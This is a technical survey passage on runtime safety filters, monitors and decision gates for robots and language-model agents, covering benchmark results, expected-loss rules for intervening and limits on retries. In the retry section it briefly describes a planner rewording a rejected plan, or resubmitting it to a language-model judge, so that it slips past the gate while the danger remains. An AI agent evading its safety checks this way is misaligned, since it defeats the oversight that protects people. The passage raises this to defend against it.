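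If the same arm is 0.2 m from its margin and its motors can slow it by 1.2 m/s each second, it needs 0.15 m to stop from 0.6 m/s. A predictive filter would therefore pass the 0.6 m/s command that the barrier function cut to 0.4 m/s. If the motors could slow the arm by only 0.25 m/s each second, the predictive filter would limit it to about 0.3 m/s, which is stricter than the barrier function. The predictive filter gets closer to the true limit in both cases because it uses the arm's actual braking ability, but it has to solve for a whole sequence of commands, while the barrier function solves for only one.

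A shield does a similar job for rules about events and their order. It blocks any action that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) builds a filter of this kind for rules written in temporal logic, the notation that RoboGuard uses for plans. The filter treats a sequence of states as a failure as soon as no future action could satisfy the rule, even if the robot has not yet broken it.

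Suppose a rule requires a robot to reach its charger before its battery runs out. The robot can work anywhere in the house until its remaining charge only just covers the trip back. From then on, the filter blocks any action that would leave the robot stranded and replaces it with one from a fallback policy designed to satisfy the rule. The paper proves that the robot will satisfy the rule whatever its task policy proposes. This guarantee is stronger than checking a plan against the rule once, as RoboGuard does, because the filter acts on the states the robot actually reaches. But computing the values the filter relies on becomes difficult as the number of possible states grows.

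### What the guarantees assume

All these filters need a motion model to predict the effect of a command. Barrier-function filters for VLAs often assume that the gripper moves exactly as commanded. In practice, a separate controller turns the command into joint movements and follows it imperfectly, so the guarantee holds for the real arm only to within this tracking error. A predictive filter relies on its model for the whole escape route, so small errors can add up. A shield can fail if an action has an effect that its model leaves out.

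Errors in the state estimate matter just as much. If the camera places the obstacle 5 cm too far away, the arm in the example stops at 0.25 m instead of 0.3 m. The margin absorbs that error, but it would not absorb one of 35 cm. The filter must also account for the obstacle's motion. If a hand approaches the arm at 0.3 m/s and their combined closing speed may not exceed 0.4 m/s, the arm is limited to 0.1 m/s. A filter that treats the hand as stationary would still allow the arm to move at 0.4 m/s.

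One response to uncertainty is to tighten the constraints. According to Gao and colleagues, the guarantee then becomes probabilistic and holds only if the robot starts from a state where a solution exists. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) deals with the case where the estimate fails altogether. When a monitor detects that the robot's perception has become unreliable, the robot switches to a fallback that uses only measurements that are still reliable. The predictive controller restricts normal operation in advance so that this fallback is always available. A flying robot might land, for example, because it needs no camera to stay safe while standing still on the ground.

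The basic barrier constraint doesn't include motor limits, so they are easy to overlook. As the speed cap in the example falls, the arm has to slow down by up to 0.8 m/s every second. An arm that can slow down by only 0.25 m/s every second needs 0.32 m to stop from 0.4 m/s, so it ends up 12 cm inside the margin even though the filter's calculation was correct. Engineers can add the motor limits to the optimisation, but it may then find no command that satisfies every constraint. Gao and colleagues therefore list a fallback for failed optimisations among the requirements for a safety filter, along with fresh state estimates and corrections the robot can carry out.

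### Filters on vision-language-action models

In December 2025, *VLSA* presented AEGIS, a barrier-function filter that works on an existing VLA without retraining. AEGIS works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth measurements turn it into a cloud of points in space.
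3. The software fits an ellipsoid around the points and another around the gripper. The distance between the two ellipsoids is h.
4. At each control step, the filter makes the smallest change to the VLA's command that satisfies the barrier constraint. This takes about 0.36 milliseconds.

The same paper introduced SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark also used to test later filters. It adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 manipulation tasks. Each task has two scenarios, one with the obstacle close to the target object and one with it in the arm's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision does not end an episode, so a robot that knocks over a bottle and then puts the bowl on the plate still succeeds. The most informative figure is therefore the share of episodes that succeed without a collision, but *VLSA* does not report it.

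Three later filters try to improve on AEGIS. AEGIS identifies its obstacle only at the start of an episode, so it cannot follow one that moves. Park, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) addressed this in *Your Model Already Knows* with a filter called KNOWS. They found that an attention head (a component that weighs parts of the camera image) in the VLA π0.5 concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. KNOWS reads this head at every step, treats all other objects as obstacles and keeps updating their positions. Its calculations take 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available.

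*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, July 2026) filters a VLA's commands while the model is still generating them. π0.5 produces a chunk of ten actions by starting with random numbers and refining them in ten rounds, a process called flow matching. After each round, the filter predicts where the gripper would go and corrects the chunk if the gripper would hit something. The model can then adapt to the correction in the remaining rounds.

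In November, *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) kept the barrier constraint but added a preferred direction. If the VLA's predicted path runs through an obstacle, the software compares a route to its left with one to its right. Each route has points for starting the detour, leaving it and rejoining the original path. The filter then favours safe commands that lead to the next point.

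The table gives averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, with stationary obstacles. All rows use π0.5 as the VLA. "Gripper moves only" means the gripper could change position but not rotate.

| Filter | Figures from | Collision avoided | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, gripper moves only | *VLSA* | 18.7% | 50.9% | not reported |
| AEGIS, gripper moves only | *VLSA* | 77.9% | 68.1% | not reported |
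| AEGIS, gripper also rotates | *VLSA* | 68.9% | 67.5% | not reported |
| AEGIS, repeat test | Park, Hong and colleagues | 64.69% | 62.81% | 47.19% |
| Route-guided repair | Park, Hong and colleagues | 69.06% | 65.00% | 49.69% |
| KNOWS | Park, Zhang and colleagues | 72.6% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| Constrained flow matching | English and colleagues | 82.81% | 81.62% | not reported |

AEGIS made the robot safer and more successful. *VLSA* explains that without the filter, the robot often knocked over obstacles, which then covered the object it was supposed to pick up.

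The repeat test gave AEGIS lower scores than the original paper, and part of the difference probably comes from the setup. The original figures of 77.9% and 68.1% are for a gripper that cannot rotate. With rotation, *VLSA* reports 68.9% and 67.5%, much closer to the repeat. Park, Hong and colleagues do not state which setting they tested, though the actions they describe include rotation. They also ran only 10 episodes per task, and their percentages fit a total of 320, so a gap of four or five points could be chance. Some other difference seems to remain, because an average AEGIS episode took 110 steps in the repeat and 258 in the original, and their paper does not explain why.

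Route guidance raised the rate of success without collision by 2.5 percentage points, or about eight of 320 episodes. Successes rose by 11 episodes in one group of tasks and fell by five in another. The overall gain is too small to show that the method helps in general.

The flow-matching result looks much stronger, but its filter received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. English and colleagues do not report the rate of success without collision. About 17% of episodes had a collision and 18% ended in failure, so the rate was at least 64%, higher than any in the table.

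With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than a stand-in for AEGIS that received the obstacle's outline from the simulator. The stand-in succeeded without collision in 59% of episodes. When the obstacles moved, its rate fell to 26%, barely above the 21% without any filter, while KNOWS reached 56%. A filter for a kitchen with people in it therefore has to keep updating where the obstacles are.

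But KNOWS relies on the VLA it is supposed to check to identify the target, the kind of dependence that Kim and colleagues warn against. If the VLA reaches for the wrong object, the attention head will probably mark that object as the target and the filter will stop protecting it. SafeLIBERO doesn't test for this, because its obstacles are objects that the VLA wouldn't be expected to pick up.

*VLSA* proves that under AEGIS the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet AEGIS had collisions in 22% to 31% of episodes. The proof assumes that the filter has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. AEGIS discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as likely noise, so the ellipsoid can be too small. *VLSA* attributes the collisions mainly to such perception errors, but these errors can't be the whole explanation. The flow-matching filter and the stand-in for AEGIS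 both had help from the simulator and still had collisions in 17% and 21% of episodes, respectively. One likely cause is that these filters protect only the gripper, so the elbow or forearm can still hit something.

### Corrections that throw the robot off its task

A VLA learns from demonstrations, most of which follow similar paths. When a filter pushes the arm up and over a bottle, the arm may end up in a position that the training data doesn't cover. *VLSA* reports that robots sometimes avoided the obstacle, then behaved erratically and never got back to the task. The effect shows up in long tasks, where AEGIS lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3% with a rotating gripper. With the same gripper, it raised the success rate in the three groups of shorter tasks.

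English and colleagues suggest that the corrections add up because a task with several stages keeps bringing the arm back to the same obstacles. On the long tasks, their filter avoided collisions about as often as AEGIS did in its published results (82.5% against 79.6%), but the robot completed 76.8% of the tasks, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. Since the avoidance rates are close, the better obstacle data probably doesn't explain most of the gap in completion. Letting the VLA adjust the rest of its movement to a correction seems to help.

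In November 2026, Huang, Chang and colleagues measured the problem on a real arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with 20 runs per condition. Without a filter, both VLAs collided in every run. With an AEGIS-style filter, neither collided, but π0.5 completed only one run in 20 on each task. Without the filter, it had completed six and nine runs on the two tasks, despite the collisions. GR00T completed eight runs in 20 on each task with the filter.

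The proposed remedy, InteR-VLA, changes the training demonstrations and leaves the filter as it is. Each VLA trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations of the task plus 150 more. For the comparison group, the extra 150 were also ordinary. One version of InteR-VLA used demonstrations that followed varied paths with nothing in the way, such as a curve or a detour to the left. The other used demonstrations that went over or around an obstacle blocking the path. All the groups had the same number of demonstrations, so any gain had to come from variety.

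With the filter on, ordinary training gave a rate of success without collision of 5% for π0.5 and 40% for GR00T. Training on varied paths raised the rate to between 65% and 75%, and training on demonstrations around obstacles raised it to between 75% and 90%. The gain is large even by this comparison, which is fairer than the one in the paper's abstract. The abstract reports an increase from 0% to 90%, but the 0% comes from robots without a filter.

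The benefit also carried over between tasks. After 100 varied demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after ordinary training alone. This suggests that developers might not have to collect varied demonstrations for every task, although two tabletop tasks are limited evidence.

InteR-VLA's training helps the robot finish its task after a correction, but the robot still needs the filter to prevent collisions. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, π0.5 collided in 20% to 35% of runs with familiar obstacle setups and in 50% to 65% with unfamiliar ones.

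### Hazards that geometry misses

All the filters tested on SafeLIBERO keep the gripper away from objects, but a robot can also do damage without bumping into anything.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, studied one such case in simulation. A conductive object can short-circuit a charged battery if it comes close to both terminals at once, but being close to only one is harmless. In one set of tests, two thirds of the hazardous events involved no contact between objects, so a contact sensor would have missed them.

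The September 2026 study compared a rule against approaching both terminals, a rule against approaching either one, and a combination of the two. Once each rule had a suitable margin, they performed almost equally well. The robot's response to a rejected command made a much bigger difference. These are the results for the rule about both terminals:

| Response to a rejected command | Task success | Episodes with a hazard |
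|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Smallest correction (barrier projection) | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| First acceptable command from a list | 50.0% | 21.9% |

This is evidence against always making the smallest possible change. A minimal correction leaves the object close to the edge of the forbidden region, where the next command may push it over. Moving away removed most of the hazard with almost no effect on the task. The comparison puts the projection at a slight disadvantage, because for this rule the filter's margin and the threshold for counting a hazard were both 20 mm, so even a slight overshoot counted. A wider margin might have reduced the difference.

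The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the size of the object the robot is carrying. With the rule about either terminal, size errors of typically 10 mm raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 12.0%. Errors twice as large in the terminals' positions raised it only to 9.4%. Position errors can make a gap look either larger or smaller than it is, but underestimating the object's size makes every gap look larger.

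Engineers wrote the battery rule by hand, and a household robot would need many more rules. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes its rule as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. A neural network uses the scene, the sentence and a proposed action to estimate how close the robot would come to breaking the rule if it took that action and then acted as safely as possible. If the robot would come too close, the filter samples other actions and picks the acceptable one most similar to the proposed action.

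The August 2026 results, all from simulation, are modest. In a task where the robot moved a block past objects it had to avoid, the filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 46%. Task success fell from 100% to 60% when the filter received exact positions from the simulator, and to 40% when it used cameras. In a wiping task with cameras, the collision rate fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped up fell from 62% to 6%.

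The sentence influenced the filter. In separate tests of the block task, the arm touched the object named in the rule in 26% of runs and an unnamed one in 74%. With objects absent from the training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so naming an object made little difference. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter does not guarantee compliance with the rule.

Even these rules only cover approaching or avoiding particular objects. A filter for spills or broken crockery would need training examples with the failures labelled, and the researchers tested whether vision-language models could label them. The most accurate of the 11 models, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe scenes. Another, RoboBrain2.0-32B, caught 85.6% of the failures but wrongly flagged 64.4% of the safe scenes. Newer models may do better. Until one can label failures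 reliably, the decision gate has to catch hazards such as putting a phone in the washing-up bowl before the arm starts to move.

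## Choosing between continuing, correcting, replanning and stopping

In the battery-recycling tests, the robot's response to a rejected command affected the results far more than the choice of rule. After detecting a danger, a gate must also determine what the robot does next, and blocking is only one option. The table lists the options, starting with the least disruptive to the task.

| Intervention | Effect on the task | Gate that can order it |
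|---|---|---|
| Continue | None | Either, by approving |
| Slow down or widen margins | Same plan, but it takes longer | Action gate |
| Correct the command | The arm leaves its path, but the plan stands | Action gate |
| Block and replan | The planner has to write a new plan | Decision gate |
| Ask a person | The task waits for an answer | Decision gate |
| Run a fallback | The robot drops the task and moves to safety, for example by pulling its arm back | Action gate |
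| Halt | All motion ends | Action gate (the decision gate can only refuse to start a plan or its next step) |

The division between the two gates follows Kim and colleagues. Some situations call for both. *Topology-Driven Anti-Entanglement Control for Soft Robots* (2026) describes a controller that leaves low-risk actions unchanged and slows the robot at moderate risk. At high risk, it substitutes a cautious motion to deal with the immediate danger and starts replanning to address whatever led the robot into it.

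The options further down the table are not always safer. In a scenario from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its gripper. The robot would do better to slow down, keep 1.0 m away from the child instead of the usual 0.3 m, and put the pan down somewhere farther away.

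### Comparing expected losses

A simple rule for choosing is to take the option with the smallest value of

p·h + c

where p is the probability that the hazard is real, h is the harm if it is real and the robot takes this option, and c is the cost the robot pays either way, such as lost time. Each option has its own h and c, but p is the same for all of them.

Suppose a monitor on the kitchen robot flags a shape at the edge of the counter that may be the owner's hand. The robot could continue, slow down or halt. The harms and other losses below are in arbitrary units, and the last three columns give the expected loss at different values of p.

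| Option | h | c | p = 0.001 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 | **1** | 50 | 200 |
| Slow down | 200 | 2 | 2.2 | **12** | 42 |
| Halt | 50 | 20 | 20.05 | 22.5 | **30** |

The best choice changes where two losses are equal. Continuing and slowing down are equally good when 1,000p = 200p + 2, which gives p = 0.0025. Slowing down and halting are equally good when 200p + 2 = 50p + 20, which gives p = 0.12. The robot should therefore slow down once there is a 1 in 400 chance that the shape is a hand, but halt only when the chance exceeds about 1 in 8.

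Halting has a low h in this example because a stationary arm holding a mug does little damage. If the arm were holding the hot pan over the counter's edge, h might be 400. The expected loss from halting would then be 400p + 20, which is greater than 200p + 2 for every p, so halting would never be the best choice.

These numbers are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Somebody has to measure an injury and a minute's delay on the same scale. p has to be a true probability, but many monitors output a score with no fixed relation to how often the hazard is real. Testing doesn't easily provide the missing data because, as Kim and colleagues point out, real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures.

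In the example, making a collision ten times as harmful lowers the threshold for slowing down from 0.0025 to about 0.0002. The threshold for halting stays at 0.12, because the robot has already ruled out continuing by then. Cutting the penalty for a halt from 20 to 5 lowers the halting threshold to 0.02. A robot that can easily resume its task should therefore stop much more readily than one that needs an engineer to restart it, even if both face the same danger.

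Many gates skip the calculation and use fixed thresholds. The gate in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) combines several risk scores into one. By default, it executes the instruction if the combined score is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if the score is above 0.30 but at most 0.70, and rejects the instruction otherwise. Such a gate is easy to inspect and adjust, but unless the score accounts for severity, the gate treats a possible water spill the same way as an equally likely burn.

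Combining scores can also hide a serious problem. If the combined score were a plain average of three, scores of 0.9, 0 and 0 would average 0.30 and the robot would go ahead. The gate therefore checks the individual scores first. It rejects the instruction if either of two scores exceeds its ceiling (0.80 for one, 0.85 for the other), and asks a question if a third exceeds 0.40. A gate that minimises expected loss needs similar limits, because a designer may want to forbid some risks to people however much time taking them would save.

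### What acting on an alarm is worth

Whether a robot should act on an alarm depends on how likely it is that something is wrong and how much the available response would help. *When to Ask for Help* (2026) formalizes this for robots with a fast policy and a slower module that can correct it. The value of calling the slower module is the probability that the fast policy is failing, multiplied by the improvement a correction would then bring. The robot should call the module only if this value exceeds the penalty for calling it.

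*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of different responses. It ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated manipulation tasks and saved the full state of the simulator and the policy at regular intervals, so that it could replay the same moment many times with different responses. In one response, the VLA continued. In another, the arm froze briefly, put down anything it was holding and pulled back before the VLA resumed. The study covers 1,562 original episodes and 128,340 replays.

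The main test of OpenVLA-OFT produced 66 failures. Only 14 of them included a saved moment from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. The recovery routine raised that number to 33. But when the VLA was weakened by adding a large amount of noise to its movements, 41 of 87 failures were recoverable with the routine, compared with 51 by continuing. A recovery motion can spoil an attempt that would have worked, so designers have to test it with the policy it is meant to rescue.

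Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping and starting again is worthwhile. They assigned a penalty of 1 to each reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run. Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, restarting would be worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

The limit is so low because a false alarm wastes much more than a correct alarm saves. About 14% of OpenVLA-OFT's runs failed, and each failed run lasted until the time limit. Stopping a failed run at once would save about 0.23, so stopping all of them would save an average of about 0.14 × 0.23 = 0.03 per run. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt, or about 1.3, and can occur in the other 86% of runs. False alarms therefore cancel the saving once their rate reaches 0.03 / (0.86 × 1.3), a little under 3%.

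Real monitors did worse. One that raised an alarm when the gripper had stopped making progress caught 88% of the failures, but only at step 133 of 220 on average. With so little time left to save, stopping on its alarms would have saved time overall only if it raised false alarms in no more than 1% of successful runs. Its actual rate was 7.25%, and stopping on its alarms increased the time per completed task by 28% compared with never intervening. A timer that stopped every run at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, added almost no time per completed task.

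Using the same alarms to trigger the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor and VLA. This fits the expected-loss rule, since the routine has a much lower c than a reset. In the main tests, the routine still showed no benefit over never intervening. With the weakened VLAs, which failed more often, one type of monitor saved money in three of six evaluations.

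All 262 failures in the study were runs that reached the time limit, so the results concern lost time, and no alarm prevented an injury or a breakage. The researchers also chose the size of the losses rather than measuring them on working robots. If a failure could injure someone, a correct alarm would save far more than 0.23 of a reset, and a much higher rate of false alarms would be acceptable. The study still shows why a monitor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but stopping and resetting in response to their alarms did not lead to a smaller loss than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons.

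### When asking is cheaper than acting

The same calculation can include asking a person. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and has a guess about the cause. It can carry out the repair that matches its guess or ask a person one question first. Here, p is the probability that the guess is right. In the paper's example, the right repair costs 1 and a wrong one adds 10, so the expected cost of acting is 11 − 10p. The expected cost of asking is 6 − 1.5p, which includes 3 for the question itself and allows for an unhelpful or wrong answer.

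A robot whose guesses are right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The expected costs are equal at about 59%. If a question has a cost of only 1, perhaps because the owner is standing next to the robot, asking is better up to 82%. If the cost is 6, asking is better only below 24%, and at 10 acting is always better. The robot should therefore ask more often when the owner is nearby than when a question would wake them.

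This calculation uses the robot's own accuracy, so a designer has to measure how often its diagnoses are right before applying the rule. A robot without a good classifier should still ask, even when such a classifier could easily diagnose the failure.

Asking also assumes that the robot has time to wait. A person may respond slowly to a warning or ignore it, and the unconscious F-16 pilot is an extreme case. In one version of the driving simulation described next, the guard could only advise the driver, played by another language model, when it judged the driver's next move unsafe. The advice cut the failure rate from 55% to 25%. With a driver who listened only to warnings that seemed urgent, it cut the rate only from 68% to 57%, even though the researchers had given the guard the correct steering action to recommend.

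### Matching the monitor to the fallback

The monitor in a safety filter has to estimate what the fallback can still achieve, but the two are usually separate pieces of software. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained the monitor and fallback together in a system called ReGuard. They argue that most guards for AI agents only detect unsafe actions and refuse them, although refusing to act can itself cause an accident.

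ReGuard is a small language model that learns by trial and error in a simulator. For each situation and proposed action, it estimates how close the system will come to failure if it takes that action and then acts as safely as it can. A negative estimate means that the system can no longer avoid failure. ReGuard uses this estimate as both monitor and fallback, allowing the proposed action if its estimate is positive and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimate.

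In the main experiment, a simulated car drives at a constant 10 m/s along a track with two obstacles and cannot brake. Every half second (5 m), the model reads a written description of the car's position, its heading and its distances to the obstacles, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. In training, the estimate also rewarded reaching the end of the track, so the fallback could drive the whole course by itself.

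When it did so, it reached the end safely in 77.3% of runs. A version given full information about the car's state as numbers instead of text succeeded in 85.2%. The difference of about eight points roughly measures what ReGuard lost by working from text with a language model. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached 39.5%, though newer models may do better.

Pandya and colleagues then tested ReGuard in its intended role, with other language models driving and ReGuard intervening only when the monitor predicted a failure. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models, but the lowest failure rate came from a monitor that responded to danger by stopping. That monitor was modelled on LlamaGuard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe.

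This result comes from how the simulation handled a stop. The car had no brakes, so the monitor "stopped" it by ending the run before the crash, and the run did not count as a failure. The success rate was no higher than with no guard, which shows the problem. A real car at 10 m/s would have continued into the obstacle. Any test that ends when the guard triggers a stop has the same flaw and sets h to zero for a halt. A fair test has to keep simulating until the robot is at rest and count any failure before then.

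Giving the LlamaGuard-style monitor a proper fallback did not help much either. One of the fallbacks tested succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, a higher rate than ReGuard's. But the monitor had learned only to recognise actions that would cause a crash in the next half second. By the time it handed over control, the car was often too close to an obstacle to steer around it.

The comparison shows clearly that the monitor has to predict far enough ahead for its fallback to work, but not that the two must be trained together. A monitor trained separately to predict the outcome of a completed fallback might do just as well, but the comparison did not include one.

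ReGuard's monitor is also imperfectly matched to its fallback. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback would have failed, so it overestimates what the fallback can do. Bajcsy and Fisac's safety-filter proof assumes that the monitor never misses such an action. Pandya and colleagues therefore offer no formal guarantee, and they state that they are not proposing that language models should drive cars.

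### Urgent failures and slow ones

Some failures leave less than a second to respond, while others leave minutes. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, divides policy failures into two groups on this basis. In an erratic failure, the robot's planned actions change from moment to moment, and it may hit something. In a failure of task progress, the robot behaves consistently but gets nowhere, for example because it stalls or drifts away from the object. Agia notes that a monitor has to catch erratic failures fast, whereas failures of progress don't need immediate intervention.

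The monitoring system Sentinel uses separate methods to detect inconsistent actions and lack of progress. Policies that output actions in chunks usually predict a new chunk before finishing the old one, so Sentinel compares the two predictions where they overlap. If they differ by more than they did in a set of successful runs, it raises an alarm. This check is fast and needs no examples of failure. A vision-language model also uses video of the robot to assess whether the task is progressing. Together, the two checks detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks.

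The type of alarm narrows the choice of response. For an erratic failure, only the action gate is fast enough, so the options are to slow down, correct the command, run a fallback or halt. If the kitchen robot has spent a minute failing to pick up a mug, it has time to replan or ask the owner, and an emergency stop would only add to the delay.

A slow failure can still have an early deadline. In the 14 OpenVLA-OFT failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found recoverable by continuing, the last point at which continuing was useful typically came at step 44, although the run did not count as a failure until step 220. That point was usually just after the robot first tried to grasp the object and, in runs where the robot later dropped it, about 34 steps before the drop. A slow failure can also become urgent if the stalled robot is holding a hot pan or blocking a doorway, so the time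 available depends on the situation as well as the type of failure.

### Replanning as a loop

When a decision gate rejects a plan, the planner generates another, and the gate checks that one too. The loop ends when the gate approves a plan or something makes the planner stop. How well the loop works depends largely on the information the planner gets from each rejection.

If the gate only refuses a plan, the planner doesn't know why it failed, so it may try the same thing again or change the wrong part. In the kitchen, it might put the phone into the bowl before the cutlery instead of after it. A gate can also return the reasons for its verdict. In SafeGate, the system by Obi and colleagues, the gate outputs the rule that determined the verdict, the hazards or missing facts that triggered it and, if needed, a question for the user. Once the user answers, the system can repeat its hazard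 analysis with the new information.

The most direct measurement of the effect of such feedback comes from software agents, not robots. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The guard checked every tool call, such as a refund or a flight change, against a formal policy. In one condition, the agent was told only that its call had not gone through. In the other, it also received the name of the violated rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. Five models each handled 278 tasks per condition.

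| | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out correctly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Feedback clearly reduced pointless repetition. One of the smaller models made about 1.9 blocked calls per denied action without feedback, and 1.4 with it. The increase in recovered actions was statistically significant, but the two-point gain in completed tasks was not. Without a guard, the agents completed 72.7% of their tasks. Most denied actions were never recovered, with or without feedback, which is partly appropriate because the agent had no right to take some of them.

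A robot's planner would probably benefit in a similar way, because it too is often a language model that calls functions. Retrying is harder for a robot, though, because the robot or the object may have moved. Its new plan therefore has to start from the current scene, while a customer-service agent can usually retry from the same state.

The guard can sometimes correct a rejected proposal by itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a denied call and proves that the policy allows the result. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the program can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40. Of the 1,613 denials the researchers examined, 252 were caused by a wrong value, and the program found a permitted change for 88 of these, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the denials with other causes needed an earlier step, the customer's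 approval, a different tool or no call at all. The researchers ran the search afterwards on recorded denials, so the agents never received the corrections.

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did apply corrections during the task, in simulated price negotiations with difficult buyers. Its controller can approve a proposal, revise it, block it or escalate it to a higher authority. If the selling agent offers a price below the permitted minimum, the controller substitutes the minimum and checks the new offer. No forbidden offer went through with either blocking alone or corrections, but corrections raised the share of negotiations ending in a valid deal from 60% to 94%.

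In a separate comparison, all 75 of the controller's fixed corrections passed their second check. When another guard had the language model revise its own proposal, only 74 of 120 revisions passed. The two systems still closed about the same number of valid deals, because a failed revision did not end the negotiation.

Fixed corrections work well when a rule involves a number, such as a price, a speed or a distance. The barrier-function filter similarly replaces a robot's unsafe command with the closest safe one. The closest safe alternative to putting a phone in a bowl of water cannot be computed in this way, so plans that fail for semantic reasons usually have to go back to the planner.

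*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) analyses when a small repair is better than a new plan. In its model, repairs take more effort and are less likely to succeed as the damage to the plan grows, while the value of replanning stays the same. Under these assumptions, there is at most one level of damage at which the better choice switches from repairing to replanning. The kitchen robot can use the dishwasher's bottom rack if the top one is full, but it needs a different plan if the dishwasher is running.

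### Why retries need a limit

Every retry gives an unsafe plan another chance to get past the gate, so a gate is much less reliable over repeated attempts than on a single plan. Suppose a gate wrongly passes 5% of unsafe plans, its errors are independent, and the planner keeps proposing unsafe plans. The probability that at least one gets through is about 40% after ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 14% after three. Keeping it below 10% would mean allowing at most two attempts.

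Real attempts are rarely independent, which can make the figure better or worse. If the planner resubmits a plan that a fixed rule rejected, the rule rejects it again, so the retry adds no risk. A language model used as a judge may give a different answer the second time, so the planner could get an unsafe plan approved by resubmitting it. The gate can prevent this by keeping a record of what it has rejected, and in LEASH a rejected action stays blocked.

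Feedback can also steer the planner towards a safe plan, making later attempts less risky than the first. But a planner that is told exactly why its plan failed may find a wording that avoids the rule without removing the danger. If the gate rejects "place phone in bowl", the planner might write "place remaining items in bowl". A gate is harder to get around this way if it checks a plan's predicted outcome rather than its wording. Designers should measure a gate's error rate over whole sequences of attempts, with the same feedback the planner would receive in use, because testing single plans misses both effects.

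*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a retry limit on agents that operate a desktop computer. After a block, the agent received a short explanation and could revise its action at most twice. If the guard rejected all three proposals, the run ended. The 45 tasks were harmless but offered an unsafe shortcut, such as deleting a user's entire browsing history when the instruction covered only one site.

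The guard made little difference. The agent completed 28 tasks safely with or without it, and the number it completed unsafely fell from 17 to 15. The limit of two revisions ended two runs, one that had been unsafe without the guard and one that had been safe. That is too few cases to judge whether the limit is a good one, but the test does show that a retry limit cannot compensate for a guard that fails to recognise most unsafe actions.

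A limit on the number of attempts can also miss a planner that keeps returning to rejected plans. The kitchen robot might propose putting the phone in the bowl, then in the dishwasher, then in the bowl again, and each plan might count as the first attempt at a new task. The gate should therefore count all rejections for the goal, and reset the count only when the robot has made progress or learned something new, such as an answer from the owner. If several different plans fail for the same reason, the problem probably lies in the instruction or the scene, and another plan from the same planner is unlikely to solve it. It is then better to ask the owner, or to drop that part of the task and continue with the rest.

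A software agent can end the run when it reaches its limit, but a robot may be holding a mug over the edge of the counter at that point. Giving up therefore has to include a physical action that is safe from whatever position the robot is in.

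## Stopping safely and handing control back

Stopping a robot arm can mean cutting the power to its motors, braking it and then cutting the power, or braking it and leaving the motors on to hold it in place. The safest choice depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

### What "halt" can mean

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

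| Stop category | Power to the motors | What happens to a moving arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Friction and mechanical brakes stop it, possibly off its planned path |
| 1 | On until the arm is still, then cut | The controller slows it down, then the mechanical brakes hold it |
| 2 | On throughout | The controller slows it down and the motors hold it |

A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the controller, so it works even when the controller has failed. Category 1 and 2 stops are gentler but need a working controller. After a category 2 stop, the robot can resume immediately, but a faulty controller could also set it moving again.

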